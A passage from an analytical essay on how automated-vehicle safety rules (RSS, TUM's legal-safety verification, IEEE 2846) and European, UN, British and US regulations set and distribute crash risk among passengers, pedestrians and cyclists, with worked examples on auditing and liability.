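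Assuming that the front car brakes at no more than 5 m/s² lets the lane carry 50% more vehicles. But if the front driver brakes at 8 m/s² because a child has run out, and the rear car does the worst that the formula allows, the rear car hits the front car at about 31 km/h. If the rear car instead held its speed during the response time and then braked at 8 m/s², it would stop with three metres to spare, so a cautious assumption about the rear car can make up for an optimistic one about the front car. If they collide, the front driver is responsible under RSS, because she exceeded the assumed braking limit and the rear car responded properly.

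*ScenePilot* (2026), which generates dangerous test scenarios, describes RSS as widely adopted and its distances as intentionally conservative. It compares them with a physical limit, the distance needed if both cars react instantly and brake as hard as they can. For two cars with the same speed and brakes, that limit is zero, so all 17 metres allow for reaction delay, acceleration and weaker braking.

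*SafeCast* (2025) tries to reduce the excess caution by inferring braking and acceleration limits from recorded traffic, with a response time of 0.8 seconds on motorways. This makes the assumptions more realistic for ordinary driving. But recordings contain few emergency stops, so the inferred braking limit may be too low for emergencies.

In *Vision Zero*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2018), who designed RSS, are open about wanting to protect traffic flow, and object that lowering a speed limit from 50 to 30 km/h lengthens journeys by 66%. They want cars to brake mildly before a situation becomes dangerous, which would also give drivers behind more warning than an emergency stop. They think a good driver prepares for unexpected but reasonable events and ignores completely unreasonable ones. Most of the dispute about RSS is over which events count as reasonable.

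### Legal safety

A group at the Technical University of Munich (TUM) developed a more general method. Pek, Manzinger and colleagues (2020), in *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents*, define legal safety as never causing an accident even though other people may do anything the traffic rules allow. Their software checks the trajectories that a planner proposes:

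1. It computes every place that other road users could lawfully reach in the next few seconds.
2. It looks for a fallback trajectory that branches off the proposed one, avoids all those places and ends in a state where the car can remain safe indefinitely, such as a standstill in a suitable spot.
3. If it finds a fallback, the car may follow the proposed trajectory as far as the branching point. If it finds no new fallback before the car gets there, the car takes the one it already has.

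According to TUM's *The accident preventers* (2020), the software looks three to six seconds ahead. If a car at a junction might turn left or right, the fallback has to avoid both paths.

The first step is a version of Fraichard's conservative forecast that excludes unlawful behaviour, like the one Koschi and Althoff use for hidden road users. By default, they assume that vehicles accelerate or brake at no more than 8 m/s² and exceed the speed limit by no more than 20%, and that pedestrians move at no more than 2 m/s. Each restriction only removes places from the forecast, so leaving out a traffic rule makes the car more cautious without making it less safe.

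When someone breaks a restriction that the software assumes road users will follow, the software relaxes that assumption for that person. For example, if it measures a car at 1.5 times the speed limit, it then allows for that car going up to 1.6 times the limit. This protects against what the driver does next, but the software did not allow for the speeding before it measured it.

Koschi and Althoff ran the forecast during four drives on a 17-kilometre route near Munich in 2019. Vehicles exceeded the acceleration limit in 0.03% of cases, while pedestrians exceeded their speed limit of 2 m/s in 5.8%. Most violations of the restrictions came from measurement errors or missing map data, but some were real. The pedestrian figure suggests that 2 m/s may be too low, since anyone who runs will exceed it.

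*Provably Safe Motion Planning for Autonomous Vehicles Through Online Verification* (Pek, 2020) reports more than a hundred tests with a BMW. The car carried out only safe trajectories, even when its planner did not account for other road users. In recorded city traffic, the safety checks did not make the car overly cautious, but this result is less certain because people in a recording cannot react to the car.

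*SanDRA* (2025) extends the method to driving decisions made by a large language model. It checks them against a forecast of lawful behaviour and computes a fallback in parallel.

### Which behaviour is foreseeable

RSS and legal safety both depend on a list of things that other people might reasonably do. The engineering association IEEE published a standard for such lists, IEEE 2846, in April 2022. For a set of traffic scenarios, it specifies the minimum assumptions about other road users that developers must consider. The current edition includes an amendment, 2846a, that covers more scenarios and road users. IEEE (2026) announced the amendment's publication in May 2026.

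A companion guide, IEEE 3321, published in April 2025, helps developers identify which assumptions apply in a scene, update them as the scene changes, and find suitable values or ranges for different performance targets, according to IEEE's working group. Two companies could therefore consider the same kinds of behaviour and still prepare for different amounts of braking. The standard also leaves out errors in perception and prediction, and the group says that following it does not guarantee safety.

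### The case for rules

The strongest argument for rules is that engineers can verify them before anyone gets hurt. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues estimate that human drivers have one fatal crash per million hours. Showing by test driving that a car is a thousand times safer would take about 30 billion miles, and any change to the planning software would mean starting again. At four million miles a week, Waymo's fleet would need more than 140 years to drive that far. Waymo showed a large reduction in serious crashes in less than 1% of that distance, so test driving is more useful than this argument suggests. But it gives results only after the cars have been on the road, and a proof can cover situations that no test car has met.

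Rules also make the automated car easier to predict. The driver in front can know what distance the automated car will keep, whereas a planner that adds up weighted risks may act differently when one estimate changes slightly.

Finally, people can debate the rules in public. RSS does not require anyone to put a value on an injury or decide whether one passenger counts for more than another. Its assumptions are quantities such as a response time in seconds, which a cyclist can question much more easily than a 35% weight on a person's greatest possible harm raised to a power.

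So far, though, the agreement has been mostly among companies. The IEEE group's eight voting members are all companies, including Waymo, Zoox, Nvidia and Uber. Regulators sometimes attend as observers. Pedestrians, cyclists and others whose behaviour the standard describes have no vote.

### Who bears the remaining risk

In a white paper, Mobileye predicts that cars using RSS would be responsible for accidents at a rate 1,000 times lower than human-driven cars. The prediction covers only accidents for which the car is responsible, and people can still be hurt in others.

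Under rules that limit fault, some of the people a car hits will have made a mistake. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues describe a pedestrian waiting at a red light while a car approaches on green. The car may drive at normal speed "without worrying about the pedestrian". It must brake if she steps out while it still has a safe distance, but it is not responsible if she steps out later and it hits her. They also let a car assume that someone hidden behind a parked vehicle will not run out.

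Children are especially likely to break that assumption, and many of them are too young to be morally at fault. Mobileye now illustrates its rule about limited visibility with a crowded school drop-off zone, where it wants cars to be cautious because children act unpredictably. The mathematics allows this because the assumed speeds can vary by location. But it does not determine how fast a hidden child might run, or which streets should count as places where children run out.

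Other people bear the risk without having made any mistake. Suppose a car has stopped on a motorway and the driver approaching it swerves away at the last moment. An automated car following that driver may detect the stopped car too late and hit it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues accept that responsibility is unclear, because the driver who swerved was not in the collision and the automated car was entitled to rely on him to keep a safe distance from whatever was ahead.

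Mobileye considers having the automated car leave enough room to stop for a hidden obstacle, such as a stopped car. At 30 m/s (108 km/h), with very strong braking, that takes 45 metres, and Mobileye rejects this gap as too defensive for a motorway. Adding half a second of response time makes it 60 metres, or two seconds. This matches the two-second rule, which Mobileye cites as a way for human drivers to keep a safe distance. The people in the stopped car therefore face a greater risk so that traffic can run closer together than that rule advises.

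People in vehicles hit from behind are also at risk, because the basic rules of RSS do not require the front car to respond to a driver approaching too fast. By the earlier estimate, such crashes make up about 40% of Waymo's injury crashes. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues explain that a duty to speed up could conflict with the duty to brake for a car ahead. The software would then have to consider all the vehicles together, which takes more computing and a different kind of proof. The rules are therefore easy to verify partly because they leave out this danger.

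The Munich forecast similarly assumes that vehicles behind keep a safe distance. In the earlier example of the deer and the lorry, the software would allow the car to brake as hard as possible, even though the lorry driver could not stop in time.

### Evasive action

Defenders of RSS can answer much of this with its fifth rule, which requires a car to avoid a collision if it can do so without causing another, even when it would not be at fault. Mobileye says, for example, that a car must swerve into the next lane to avoid something that suddenly appears, even if this breaks a rule about lane markings. A stationary car with free space ahead would also have to move out of the way of a speeding driver.

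This duty is a good reply to the objection that a car under RSS would simply run over a careless pedestrian. But the duty begins only once the situation is dangerous, and by then the car may be going too fast to avoid a crash. RSS does not require the car to slow down beforehand for behaviour it can assume will not happen.

The formal version of the rule also does not account for some victims. In Goodall's example, a waiting car can shield a pedestrian from a distracted driver. Taken literally, the definition requires the car to move aside because it can escape the driver and still respond properly to everyone else, even if the driver would then hit the pedestrian.

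The rule also does not compare the sizes of different risks. Suppose a car swerves to miss a child and comes slightly too close to a car in the next lane. If going a little further would save the child and cause a scrape at worst, a planner that minimised total risk would keep going, but the rule requires the car to stop moving towards the other car after its response time.

### Assumptions as risk allocation

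Designers who follow rules still divide risk when they choose the assumptions behind them. Suppose a pedestrian becomes visible two metres to the side of a car's path. With the delay and braking assumed for the Santa Monica collision, a car that allows for a pedestrian speed of 2 m/s, Koschi and Althoff's default, can travel at 25 mph and be sure that its front will not hit her. If it allows for 3 m/s, a modest running speed, it must slow to about 15 mph. Assuming the lower pedestrian speed saves passengers time and puts the risk on anyone who runs. A designer who weighed the delay against the danger would face the same trade-off, but would have to state it explicitly.

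Rules and risk weighing can nevertheless work together in ordinary driving. RSS and the Munich software can both check trajectories from any planner, so the rules can exclude some trajectories and a cost function can choose among the rest. Rules alone may leave companies too much discretion. If all four options for overtaking the cyclist kept the required distances, a company could obey every rule and still choose option A, which puts its passenger first.

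The cost function can also count dangers that the rules let the car ignore, such as a pedestrian crossing on red. Geisslinger's planner does something similar, in that its responsibility term reduces the weight given to a rule-breaker's safety, but never to zero. Risk estimates could also help set the assumptions by showing how many people each assumed value would leave exposed on a given kind of street.

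The two approaches conflict when breaking a rule would prevent harm. *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions* (2025) argues that RSS can assign responsibility wrongly when a vehicle's departure from its proper response benefits other road users. For example, a car might brake slightly less than the rule requires because a motorcyclist is close behind.

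Letting the risk estimate overrule the rule means the proof no longer covers the car, but always following the rule may leave the motorcyclist with an injury that the car could have prevented. Koschi and Althoff keep the rules in force until a collision is inevitable, then have the car switch to reducing the harm. This preserves the guarantee in ordinary driving, but it would not help the motorcyclist, because the car could still obey the rule by braking harder.

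## Who sets the acceptable level and distribution of risk

Governments decide whether a company's cars may use public roads, regardless of whether the company relies on rules, weights or both. A law can limit the total risk a fleet creates, how the fleet divides that risk, or both. By late 2026, most official rules dealt mainly with the total, and the few binding limits on distribution applied mostly in emergencies.

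### Positive risk balance

The best-known test for total risk comes from Germany's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017), whose 14 members included a former constitutional judge, an auxiliary bishop and executives from Daimler and Volkswagen. The second of its 20 rules allows licensing only if automated driving promises "at least a diminution in harm compared with human driving", which the commission calls a positive balance of risks. If that condition is met, the third rule permits risks that technology cannot remove. The rules were advice to the transport minister and have no legal force of their own.

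An invented example shows what this test can miss. Suppose automated vehicles replace human drivers throughout a region, nobody travels more or less than before, and yearly deaths change as follows:

| People killed in a year | Human drivers | Automated fleet |
|---|---|---|
| In vehicles | 60 | 20 |
| Pedestrians | 25 | 18 |
| Cyclists | 15 | 22 |
| **Total** | **100** | **60** |

A fleet could save 40 lives a year and easily meet a standard for overall safety while seven more cyclists die. This could happen if the software kept well away from oncoming traffic by passing close to cyclists.

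Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, treat a positive risk balance as necessary but not sufficient. They cite Goodall's remark that automated vehicles might be unacceptable if they killed 1,000 fewer car occupants but 100 more pedestrians, despite saving 900 lives overall. They also imagine a case in which total deaths halve but every victim is a child getting on or off a school bus. Such a pattern should worry even someone who cares only about the total, because deaths with a common cause are often the easiest to prevent.

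A higher death count does not always mean that a fleet has shifted risk. If people in the region had started cycling 50% more because the roads felt safer, 22 deaths would mean slightly less danger per mile than 15 did before. Regulators need to know how much each group travels as well as how many of its members die.

Totals are also hard to compare fairly. In Pennsylvania, the death rate per mile is about five times higher on the most dangerous type of road than on the safest, so a fleet can look good by keeping to safe roads. Koopman and Widen also describe a "risk subsidy", in which automatic emergency braking makes a new car safer than the average car, but the driving software makes it more dangerous than it would be with a human at the wheel. Because the car is still safer than average, the comparison hides the harm the software does.

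People also disagree about how large the improvement should be. Koopman and Widen cite a 2018 study that found that people might tolerate automated vehicles four to five times as safe as human drivers, but that broad acceptance would require a hundredfold improvement.

### The cost of waiting

Insisting on a fair distribution could delay a technology that saves lives. If a regulator kept the example fleet off the road for a year, seven fewer cyclists would die, but 47 more people in vehicles or on foot would die. Menon and Alexander, in *A safety-case approach to the ethics of autonomous vehicles*, cite an estimate that introducing automated vehicles as soon as they are slightly safer than ordinary ones, rather than following a cautious policy, would save 500,000 lives over fifty years. They object that the total obscures who would die and whether those people had agreed to the change.

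The net loss of 40 lives also assumes that the regulator must either accept the fleet as it is or ban it. Suppose that giving cyclists more room would return cyclist deaths to 15 but raise deaths in vehicles from 20 to 30. The total would be 63, so protecting cyclists would mean a net loss of three lives a year instead of 40. If the new software took a year to develop, the regulator could meanwhile restrict the fleet to roads with few cyclists, so delay, though a strong argument against a ban, is a much weaker one against requiring changes.

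Some people might accept more deaths now so that the technology improves faster and saves more lives later. Koopman and Widen point out that this transfers risk from future road users to present ones. Present road users would bear a definite increase in risk for an improvement that may never come.

### Germany and the European Union

The German commission also made rules about distribution. Cars should drive defensively and pose as little risk as possible to vulnerable road users. In an unavoidable accident, software must not distinguish people by features such as age or gender, or offset victims against one another, and those who create traffic risks must not sacrifice uninvolved people. But the commission says general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable. These rules are consistent if the programming lowers everyone's risk in advance, but they conflict if it lowers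 some people's risk by raising other people's, as in the example.

Germany legalised Level 4 vehicles in 2021, but only in operating areas that the authorities have individually approved, according to *Autonomes Fahren* (2026), by the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, the German parliament's research service. The law gives human life the highest priority when some harm is inevitable. It also forbids software to weigh lives by personal characteristics.

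An ordinance, the Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr's *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung* (2022), sets the tests for total risk. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* (Nolte, Brettin and colleagues, 2025), which examined the ordinance before its latest amendment in May 2026, found that these tests contradict one another. One clause forbids any danger to life and limb, which, taken literally, would keep every vehicle off the road. Another allows danger up to the general risk typical of local traffic, and an annex calls for evidence that the vehicle is safer than human-driven ones.

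The European Commission's *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2020), a non-binding report by independent experts, sets the strictest limit on distribution. As Koopman and Widen summarise it, no category of road user should face more harm than before, even if total harm falls. The report also suggests that vehicles should adapt their behaviour to reduce existing inequalities in risk. The example fleet would break the limit on harm. That limit seems too strict, because it would also rule out a fleet that saved 80 lives a year but killed one more cyclist. The result depends on how regulators draw the categories. If the groups are narrow enough, such as people who cycle at night in the rain, one of them will nearly always be worse off.

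*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets the binding European rules. A vehicle must be free of "unreasonable risk", meaning that the overall risk to its occupants and other road users must be no higher than with a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations. The manufacturer sets the detailed criteria. A footnote gives one death per ten million hours of operation as a suggested measure, but manufacturers may use others if they can justify them.

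At an average of 20 mph, that limit comes to one death per 200 million miles. According to Koopman and Widen's figures, human drivers have about one death per 192 million miles in Britain and one per 74 million in the United States. A fleet would have to drive about 30 million hours, or 600 million miles, without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate was below the limit. That is more than twice the distance Waymo had driven by June 2026. Because the limit is per hour, it allows slower vehicles more deaths per mile.

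The regulation limits how software may distribute risk in emergencies. The software may not weigh lives by personal characteristics, and the protection of people outside the vehicle "shall not be subordinated" to that of people inside. The software should also take road users' vulnerability into account. These clauses apply when a collision threatens, so they do not directly limit how closely a car may pass a cyclist in ordinary driving.

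The technical annex divides risk less openly. Hard braking can throw standing passengers to the floor. For a vehicle carrying standing passengers, the test values are based on braking at 2.4 m/s² when another vehicle cuts in, but at 6 m/s² for a pedestrian or cyclist. At a closing speed of 60 km/h, such a vehicle has to avoid one that cuts in only if the time to collision is above 3.63 seconds. For a vehicle with belted passengers, the threshold is 1.64 seconds. The drafters thus accepted a greater risk of passengers falling to protect pedestrians and cyclists, but not to protect people in other vehicles.

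Another test requires a car to lose at least 20 km/h before hitting a pedestrian who emerges from behind an obstruction. A car that approaches at 50 km/h and hits the pedestrian at 30 km/h can pass, while one that slows from 25 km/h to 8 km/h would fail on a literal reading because it has lost only 17 km/h. The braking test alone therefore does not reward approaching slowly. The regulation separately requires safe speeds and anticipation of hidden pedestrians, so an authority need not approve the faster car.

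The regulation is in force, but EU approval covers only small series of up to 1,500 Level 4 vehicles, according to the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages. An amendment in force since 24 March 2026 removed this limit for automated valet parking, as Connected Automated Driving's *New EU rules pave the way for large-scale deployment* (2026) reports.

### The careful and competent driver

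The new UN Regulation 185 requires automated vehicles to be at least as safe as a "competent and careful" human driver, a higher benchmark than the average driver. Manufacturers must also run an audited safety management system, monitor their vehicles in service and store safety data, according to UN News (2026). Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains that the UN approach relies on a safety case instead of a single pass mark. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a vehicle is safe enough.

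The regulation was not yet in force in December 2026. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of it on 30 July, and it takes effect six months later unless more than a fifth of the treaty's parties object. Bennett Jones' *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* explains that a companion text, Global Technical Regulation 26, serves countries such as Canada that must write the requirements into domestic law.

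Manufacturers will have some freedom to decide what a careful driver would do. A proposal for official guidance, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, lets them use a model of a reference driver, a list of good behaviours or both. They must explain their choice, but no approach counts as better than another. Two companies could therefore measure their cars against different standards. The benchmark also doesn't settle how risk should be distributed, since a car could match a careful driver's overall safety while exposing cyclists to more risk and its passengers to less.

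Britain has gone furthest towards a legal limit on distribution. Section 2 of its Automated Vehicles Act, *Statement of safety principles* (2024), requires ministers to write principles intended to ensure that automated vehicles are at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers, and that their use makes British roads safer than they would otherwise be. A fleet could meet the first aim but not the second if it drew people away from buses and trains and so added traffic.

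The sixth of ten draft principles in the Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026) requires vehicles to improve safety for all, "avoiding any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users". Unlike the EU's emergency clauses, this would cover ordinary driving. But the draft does not define "disproportionate", so a company might argue that the 40 lives saved in the example justify the 47% rise in cyclist deaths.

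The draft sets the standard at "equivalent" to careful drivers, although the Act would allow a higher one. The department reasons that a higher standard would go beyond the UN rules and delay the safety benefits. It also rejected a numerical target, because no self-driving fleet operates at a large enough scale in Britain for anyone to collect enough crash data, and because crash figures become available only after the vehicles are on the road.

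The department instead wants examiners to look for behaviours such as anticipating hazards and adapting to the weather. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a similar approach that defines a careful driver as someone good enough to start training as a driving examiner. Examiners can assess behaviour even though nobody knows how often careful drivers crash, and they can object that a car passed a school too fast even if it then braked perfectly. But assessing behaviour is a weak check on how a car distributes risk, because an examiner might pass both a car that leaves cyclists 1.2 metres and one that leaves them 1.5 metres.

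According to the British Insurance Brokers' Association (BIBA, 2026), the consultation on the draft ran until 9 September 2026, and the final version should go to Parliament in 2027. Beyond the Vote (2026) expects the full regulatory framework by late 2027.

### The United States and voluntary standards

In the United States, companies largely decide how much crash risk is acceptable and how to distribute it, until something goes wrong. Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, and no federal agency approves a vehicle before sale. NHTSA can require a recall if it finds a defect that poses an unreasonable risk, but no federal rule sets a numerical threshold for "unreasonable" or specifies how a fleet should distribute risk.

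NHTSA once raised the question of distribution. In its *Federal Automated Vehicles Policy* of September 2016, it asked companies to report voluntarily on 15 subjects, including ethics. It wanted them to resolve conflicts between safety, mobility and legality consciously and openly, with advice from regulators, passengers and vulnerable road users. A year later, in *Automated Driving Systems 2.0*, the agency cut the list to 12 and left ethics for further discussion and research. Both documents were only guidance, so dropping ethics withdrew a request for openness but did not remove a legal duty.

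State rules mainly cover permits and traffic law. California's permit rules have required manufacturers to certify that they have tested their vehicles and are satisfied they are safe. Since July 2026, police there can also issue a notice to a company when its driverless car breaks a traffic law. A 2025 Texas law requires driverless commercial services to have state authorisation. These rules do not require companies to show how their software divides risk.

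Three voluntary standards provide some of the detail. UL 4600, which Koopman helped to write, calls for an independently assessed safety case with explicit claims, arguments and evidence. It sets no acceptable level of risk and excludes the ethics of a vehicle's behaviour. ISO/TS 5083, published in 2025, gives developers guidance on setting criteria for acceptable risk and gathering evidence for a safety case. ISO 39003, published in 2023, deals directly with ethics. It lists considerations that a manufacturer's decision process should address, but doesn't prescribe outcomes or methods or require a full safety case. A company could follow all three standards and still choose any of the four options for overtaking the cyclist.

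Menon and Alexander propose closing this gap by including an ethical position in the safety case. For example, a company might claim that its cars never raise a cyclist's risk above what a careful driver would impose. It would then have to turn that claim into requirements for speed and distance, and show that the cars meet them. An outsider could then check whether the software follows the company's chosen principle, although the method does not identify which principle is right.

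The example fleet, which saves 40 lives but endangers cyclists, would get different results under these rules:

| Rule | Total risk | Extra risk to cyclists |
|---|---|---|
| German ethics rules | Acceptable | Unacceptable if the cars could avoid it |
| German law and ordinance | Acceptable, unless the ban on any danger applies literally | No clear limit |
| EU expert group | A lower total is not enough | Unacceptable |
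| EU regulation | Probably acceptable | Limited mainly in emergencies |
| UN Regulation 185 | Depends on how safe a careful driver would be | Not settled by the careful-driver test |
| British Act and draft principles | Depends on how safe a careful driver would be | Unacceptable if "disproportionate" |
| US federal law | No approval test before sale | Recall possible if the risk is unreasonable |

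### Who should choose the settings

Manufacturers know their own systems best but, as Menon and Alexander note, are not personally exposed to the risk they set. While the EU regulation was still a draft, ETSC, a European road safety group, argued that authorities should set the acceptable levels. It also wanted them to count serious injuries as well as deaths and to tighten the limits over time.

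Letting owners choose how risk is allocated affects third parties, even in the appealing case where an owner wants to accept more risk for someone else's benefit. In the overtaking example, changing from the option with the least total risk (C) to the one that protects whoever is worst off (D) makes the cyclist safer but increases the risk to the oncoming driver, who has no say in the owner's settings. Owners could safely control comfort, and perhaps whether to travel more slowly, but not how much risk other people bear.

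The public can help to choose a standard. In six workshops for the British government, people moderately supported the careful and competent benchmark, and supported it more once they understood that it was higher than the standard of the average driver. In an earlier British consultation, 56% of respondents favoured the benchmark and 39% opposed it. These results don't show how wide a gap people want vehicles to leave beside a cyclist. Workshops could examine that question if organisers told participants what injuries and delays were likely with several different gaps, and who would suffer them.

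A regulator has an advantage over all of these because its limits bind every company, so none gains customers by putting passengers first. It would make sense for regulators to consult the people affected, then limit both total risk and the increase in risk that any large group may face. Manufacturers would choose trajectories within those limits. They would still be free to choose between C and D if both are safer for everyone than human driving. If regulators care about that choice, they need a rule for comparing software designs with each other as well as with human driving.

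Koopman and Widen suggest a simple interim rule for unavoidable crashes. Once the software predicts an injury, it may try to reduce the harm but may not endanger anyone who was safe on the planned path. A regulator could adopt this rule without comparing the value of lives. But it would forbid a swerve that saved a child but caused another driver a minor injury.

### Finding risk transfer in fleet data

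For each group of road users, an auditor could divide the fleet's injury or death rate by the rate for human drivers in the same places. In the example, the ratio is 0.6 overall and 1.47 for cyclists. A ratio above 1 for one group and a lower ratio overall suggest that the fleet has shifted risk onto that group.

Chance can produce the same pattern. A 95% Poisson interval around 22 cyclist deaths runs from about 14 to 33, so one year's figures are compatible with no change from 15. Two such years would be fairly strong evidence of a change, because the interval around 44 deaths runs from 32 to 59, which excludes the 30 that human drivers would have caused. Injuries are more common than deaths, so a shift would show up in them sooner. But if nothing had changed, an auditor who checked 20 groups at the 5% level would still find one false alarm on average, so she should choose the groups in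 advance or confirm any finding with new data.

Crash counts should include crashes that were someone else's fault. Koopman and Widen imagine a fleet whose cars are rear-ended twice as often as human-driven cars, with the other driver at fault every time. They want a fleet to do better than human drivers both in the crashes it causes and in all its crashes.

Comparing a fleet with human drivers can still miss a transfer of risk. Waymo's cars have far fewer injury crashes with cyclists than human drivers do. If Waymo changed its software to pass cyclists more closely, cyclists might be less safe than before the update but still much safer than with human drivers. An auditor would have to compare the new software with the old to find the transfer.

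The auditor can detect such a change much sooner from driving data than from crashes. Suppose cars leave cyclists 1.5 metres on average, with a standard deviation of 0.3 metres, and an update cuts the average to 1.4. With 1,000 independent passes before the update and 1,000 after, the standard error of the difference is about 1.3 centimetres, so a 10-centimetre change would be easy to detect. The cars might also have slowed down, which could offset the smaller gap. To check, the auditor could run both versions of the software through the same recorded scenes and add up the risk to each group. She should use her own risk model, since the company's may contain the error she is looking for.

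Current rules do not guarantee data on how automated vehicles distribute risk in ordinary driving. The EU regulation requires vehicles to record events such as collisions and emergency manoeuvres, but they have to keep lane-change records only from the 30 seconds before certain events, such as a collision. These records help investigators reconstruct a crash, but they cannot be used to measure how closely a fleet passes cyclists on an ordinary day. In the United States, companies do not have to report their mileage. British ministers will have to publish a yearly assessment of the fleet against the safety principles, and they will need figures for each group of road users if the clause on disproportionate risk is to have any effect.

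The German commission wanted the guidance for programming automated vehicles to be public and reviewed by an independent body. Companies could reasonably keep their source code and raw recordings confidential if an independent auditor had access to them. The public would need only the ceiling on risk, the weights or the assumptions about other people's behaviour, and the resulting risk to each group. Publishing the weights alone would not be enough, since planners with different weights can drive almost identically.

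### What liability rewards

Courts and insurers affect these choices too, because a company will try hardest to avoid the harm it has to pay for. In the overtaking example, the risks to the passenger, the cyclist and the oncoming driver are 1, 8 and 2 under the passengers-first option (A), and 2, 6 and 1 under option C. Suppose each unit of harm costs the company p for its passenger, including lost custom, w for the cyclist and 1 for the oncoming driver. Option A is then cheaper than C if

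p + 8w + 2 < 2p + 6w + 1

which simplifies to p > 1 + 2w. If the company pays the cyclist's full losses (w = 1), it gains from putting its passenger first only when harm to the passenger costs it more than three times as much as harm to a stranger. If cyclists recover only half their losses, the threshold falls to two. Option D would be cheapest only if harm to the cyclist cost much more than harm to anyone else. Full compensation therefore pushes companies towards the least total risk, but not towards extra protection for the worst-off.

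The legal test for liability also matters. Koopman and Widen want courts to hold driving software to the same negligence standard as a human driver, with the manufacturer responsible. In ordinary crashes, this would give victims a simpler claim than product liability, which the German commission prefers. It would also stop a company from excusing a crash in which its car ran a red light by citing the car's good average safety record, just as a person who has saved a thousand lives may not kill one. But a company that pays only for negligence has little financial reason to prevent crashes that are legally someone else's fault, such as when its car brakes hard and is hit from behind.

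German law also protects victims by making a vehicle's keeper liable even without fault, so an injured cyclist does not have to prove what went wrong in the software. The Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages call the division of responsibility between insurers and manufacturers the largest unresolved challenge. If insurers cannot recover their costs from the manufacturer, they will pass them on to keepers through premiums, and the costs will affect the manufacturer only if keepers buy safer cars.

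Liability can also discourage companies from writing down their choices about risk. A document showing that a company accepted more risk to cyclists to protect passengers would help an injured cyclist's lawyer. Training a neural network on human driving can result in the same trade-off without such a document. A company would gain less from leaving its choices undocumented if every manufacturer had to report the risk to each group before approval.
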